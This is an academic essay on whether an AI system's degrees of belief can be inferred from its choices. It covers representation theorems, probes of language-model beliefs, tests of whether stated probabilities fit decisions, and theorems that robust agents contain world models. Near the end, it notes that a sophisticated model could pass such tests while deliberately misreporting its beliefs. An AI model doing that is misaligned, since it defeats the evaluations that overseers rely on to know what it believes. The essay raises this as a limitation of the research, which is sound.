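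Some decision theorists hoped to infer people's degrees of belief from behavior alone. Savage and others proved *representation theorems*, which show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility under some probability distribution. The theorems don't establish that this distribution gives the person's actual degrees of belief.

Lyle Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief*, showed that the same preferences also fit numbers that aren't probabilities. Replace each probability p with b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. Then rank options by weighting each possible loss by b, adding up the results, and subtracting the unweighted sum of the losses. Because

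Σ(9p + 1)ℓ − Σℓ = 9Σpℓ,

this ranks every option exactly as expected loss does. Someone who chooses as if the probability of ice were 0.1 also chooses as if it had a "degree" of 1.9 out of 10. The theorem doesn't show which of these, if either, is in the person's head.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007), in *What Are Degrees of Belief?*, described a monk who is confident that a mountain stands across the valley but has no preferences about anything. If degrees of belief were just a summary of preferences, the monk couldn't be confident of this. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, concluded that representation theorems can neither define degrees of belief nor justify the rule of maximizing expected utility. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, also objected to using the theorems as a definition,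 because nothing in a representation theorem shows that the probabilities it constructs are the person's degrees of belief.

An interpretationist can answer Zynda that ordinary probabilities give a simpler account of the same choices. This reply is reasonable, but it does little to help someone infer a belief from a minimax rule. A representation theorem starts from a person's preferences among all possible options, whereas a least favorable prior fits only the top-ranked rule. The two explanations of the car's speed also lead to different predictions about the gritting truck, so they are not two notations for the same thing.

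### Belief as an internal state

On *representational* views, a belief is an internal state that tracks the world and guides action. The 4 percent is then the natural candidate for the car's belief, whatever its behavior suggests. *Are language models rational?* (2024), which applies this view to language models, adds a condition that separates beliefs from other internal states: a belief is defective if it isn't true. By this standard, the 4 percent is defective if ice covers only 1 percent of the road. The standard doesn't apply to a least favorable prior, which is chosen to make the decision hard.

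Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state of a language model is belief-like. Each comes in degrees:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it roughly obeys logic and probability, and rephrasing a sentence doesn't change it.
- *Uniformity*: researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
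- *Use*: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

Researchers often look for beliefs with a *probe*, a small separate model that reads a network's internal activity, but a probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what the network believes. One probe distinguished true from false statements more than 80 percent of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. The probe had picked up something that accompanied truth in the original sentences. A number in the car's network might likewise track ice only because it tracks air temperature, and would be wrong on bridges, which freeze sooner than other roads. To test whether the network uses the number, researchers can change it directly and see whether the car changes speed.

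In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a language model usually mean it literally, as a state that helps cause the model's behavior. They think it plausible that such states exist but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt the methods that researchers use to measure confidence. Researchers can ask the model for a number, count how often it repeats an answer, or read off the probability it gives to the word "True", but all three methods have problems. The frequency of an answer, for example, depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. A model that answers "True" 75 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 will do so 90 percent of the time at 0.5 and 63 percent of the time at 2. The user picks the temperature, so at most one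 of these figures can be the model's own confidence. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, but see no positive reason to trust that even those frequencies reveal confidence.

Herrmann and Levinstein preferred to look inside models partly because a language model's behavior in 2024 gave little evidence of what it believed. The model had no clear preferences, and nobody could reward it for a good forecast. That reason is weaker now that researchers test models on hundreds of decisions with stated payoffs.

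### Whether models' probabilities fit their choices

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave four versions of language models 200 cases in each of four medical tasks. They asked for the probability of a condition in one conversation, and in another they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They assumed nothing about how the model weighs different mistakes. If the stated probability sums up what the model knows about the patient, then knowing the decision as well shouldn't help anyone predict the true diagnosis.

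Adding a model's decision to its stated probability improved predictions of the diagnosis in all 16 combinations of model and task, so the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities left out. The average error fell by 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout and by 5 to 6 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and the two versions of GPT-5. A separate test checked whether the decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one.

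Yamin and colleagues also told the models that they would be scored by squared error, then asked for the probabilities again. A least favorable prior can change with the loss, but an honest report of a belief shouldn't. For three of the four model versions, the answers changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question, but Llama's changed much more.

Smolin and Wilder ran a larger test with newer models. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will have the higher average result. For each case, they asked for 3 probability judgments and 13 decisions. They tried to predict each model's answers from a single hidden number per case, representing the model's supposed degree of belief. They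 required that a higher number make the model more likely to act, which rules out many contrived ways of fitting the data.

For the most capable models, the hidden number ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A two-dimensional hidden state gave no detectable improvement. For these models, a single stated probability also had more than 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable. An interpretationist has good reason to attribute degrees of belief to the strong models, at least on questions like these.

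But these degrees of belief don't form one coherent prior. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of logically related events in stock market data and calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. For instance, if a model gives 0.50 to a stock rising and 0.55 to it not rising, the guaranteed profit is 0.05 on tickets that pay 1. Andrews and Sarkar found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the question could make it ten times worse. This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's result, which concerns many answers about one event at a time, not how answers about different events fit together.

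It is also unclear whether the number represents what the model believes in general or only what it believes after a particular line of reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to the same case came from differences in the preceding reasoning. The weights alone therefore don't determine what a model will believe about a case after reasoning about it.

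### What a robust agent has to know

Robust behavior can be evidence of knowledge even when it is poor evidence of a prior. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate *causal model* of that environment. A causal model describes which things influence which others, and how strongly, so it can be used to predict the effects of changing one of them.

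*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains the idea with an agent that must choose between two treatments, where a hidden fact about the patient determines which works. Suppose treatment A works for 80 percent of patients and treatment B for the rest. We tell the agent that, with probability r, an earlier drug has made the patient need B. Treatment A then works with probability 0.8(1 − r), so the best choice changes from A to B at r = 0.375. An observer who sees the agent switch there can calculate the 0.8. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, the observer can conclude only that the figure is between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt's proof uses such switching points to recover the probabilities and causal links among all the variables that affect the outcome, except in a few finely balanced cases.

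Since the 0.8 is a base rate, the theorem doesn't automatically favor conditional knowledge over a prior. The agent needs the base rate because we described the change relative to normal conditions. Suppose we instead tell the car what share of the road is icy. If a crash has a loss of 30 and the car crashes on 30 percent of icy stretches when it drives fast, then driving fast on ice has an expected loss of 9. A car with no regret starts to slow down when the share of ice reaches 10 percent. From this, an observer who knows the losses can calculate the 30 percent chance of a crash given ice and high speed, but not how common the car thinks ice usually is.

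Worst-case training often resembles this second case. The adversary keeps changing how common ice is, while the effect of ice on the tires stays the same in every environment. If the resulting car drives well however common ice is, it must have learned how ice affects the tires, but it may have no settled belief about how common ice is.

The argument works only if the regret is low, and a minimax rule can have high regret. Richens and Everitt assume the agent knows what has changed. A car that can't detect ice or learn how common it is can't do well on both icy and dry roads. Its lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.9, barely better than the 1.0 from always driving slowly. Such a car is robust only in the sense that no available policy has lower worst-case regret, and the theorem doesn't imply that it knows anything about ice.

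Agents that can learn from experience are an intermediate case. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that isn't told which environment it is in. They prove that if the agent does nearly as well as possible in two environments, its memory must differ between them at any point where they call for different actions. For example, a car that reaches the same bend on an icy track and on a dry one has to remember whether it has been skidding. That memory functions much like a belief about the road, although the proof doesn't assume that the car updates it by Bayes' theorem.

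Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the argument to agents that pursue goals with several steps. An observer can offer the agent a choice such as "succeed at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times" and watch where its preference switches as k increases. If an action has a true success probability of P, and the agent's success rate is always within a fraction δ of the best possible, the observer's estimate of P is off by at most

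√(2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)]).

For an action that works half the time and an agent that never falls short, the error is at most 0.10 with 51 steps and 0.05 with 201. But if the agent optimizes only for the next step, an observer can learn nothing useful about P, because the agent's choice depends only on which action is more likely to succeed, not on how likely it is. The as-if prior of the car that slows down has the same weakness, because one choice shows only whether the probability is above or below 10 percent.

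The 2025 proof covers only agents that never randomize, which excludes many minimax rules. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that randomize, though the recovered model is less accurate. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) shows that low average regret over the test goals is enough, without a guarantee for every goal. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

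This limits how far anyone can generalize from an agent's competence. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent's behavior can reveal an accurate model of the parts of the world it handles well, but that any model built from its behavior elsewhere must contain errors. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that knows exactly how two treatments affect its current patients. Some new patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models fit everything the AI has done so far, but they disagree about which treatment is better for these patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI might expect the first treatment to do better by as much as 0.4, or the second by as much as 0.8.

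Even where the theorems apply, they show only that someone could extract a model from the agent's choices. That may be enough for an interpretationist to say the agent has beliefs. A representational account also requires the network to store the information in a form that guides those choices, and only research on the network's internals can establish that.

### Changing only the stakes

The most direct way to tell belief from caution is to keep the evidence fixed, change the losses, and see whether the probability moves. Suppose the loss from driving fast over ice rises from 9 to 19, so that slowing down is worthwhile above 5 percent instead of 10. The possible explanations of the car's behavior lead to different predictions:

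| What guides the car | Its probability of ice | Its speed |
|---|---|---|
| A belief, with losses weighed as given | Stays the same | Slows down above 5% |
| A belief plus a safety margin | Stays the same | Slows down at some point below 5% |
| A probability inflated for caution | Rises | Slows down sooner than its evidence justifies |
| A minimax rule for a car with no information about ice | Least favorable prior falls from 10% to 5% | Drives fast 5% of the time instead of 10% |

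Speed alone can't separate the second row from the third, so the test also needs the probability. Engineers can ask a language model for it, but they would have to read it from inside a network like the car's. They would also need to make sure the new losses aren't themselves evidence, for instance by telling the system that they chose the losses at random.

Language models are easy to test because the stakes can be stated in the prompt. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses nearly the ideal design. A model states its confidence and either answers or abstains, gaining 1 point for a correct answer, losing λ points for a wrong one and getting 0 for abstaining. Only λ changes between versions of the prompt. Answering is worthwhile if the probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50 percent when λ = 1 and 90 percent when λ = 9. A model that is 80 percent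 sure should therefore answer in the first case and abstain in the second, while reporting 80 percent in both.

Smolin and Wilder varied the stakes too. They told models that missing a case was 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as bad as a false alarm, or gave them equivalent bets or probability thresholds. Their main analysis can't rule out inflated probabilities, because it fits a separate threshold to each decision. A model whose belief rose with the stakes would appear to have a lower threshold. But they plotted the thresholds of three models, and those of the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, were close to the ones it should have used. This suggests that it neither inflated its probabilities much nor added much of an extra safety margin, unless something else canceled them out. The weaker models often had higher thresholds when the same choice was described as a bet.

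Other experiments are less encouraging. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several in which models abstained more as the penalty grew, but not at the points that would have maximized their score. In some, wording such as an instruction to abstain had a larger effect than the size of the penalty. A model like this may still have a degree of belief, since the failure could be in how it acts on its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) separates confidence from action by estimating, over 1,000 questions, the confidence level at which a model is equally likely to answer and to abstain. Extra caution would raise this level without changing the model's confidence in any answer.

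The test is harder to run on a network whose losses were fixed during training, as the car's were, because there is no prompt to change. Engineers would have to train a second network on the same roads with different losses, then compare the two networks' internal probabilities. If the roads were not the same, the adversary might give the second network a different amount of ice, and the difference in training data would change its probability.

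No stated or internal probability is conclusive evidence by itself of what a system believes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues point out that a sophisticated model could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. Side bets and direct changes to the internal number make a mismatch between reports and beliefs easier to detect, because a number the system really uses should affect all of its decisions about ice.

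The clinic's network shows that a system can pass the stakes test and still be wrong. The probability it reports after a positive test is three times too high, but that probability doesn't depend on how bad it would be to miss a case, and it falls after a negative test, as it should. Suppose a larger system used this number to refer patients, order supplies and plan staffing. An interpretationist would then have good reason to say that the system believes the patient probably has the condition, and so would someone who had found the number inside the system and confirmed that it guided those decisions. A different training loss might have produced a different number, but that concerns how the system acquired the belief. The engineers' worst-case training produced a system that treats every new patient as if half of the clinic's patients had the condition, although the engineers never thought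 so themselves.
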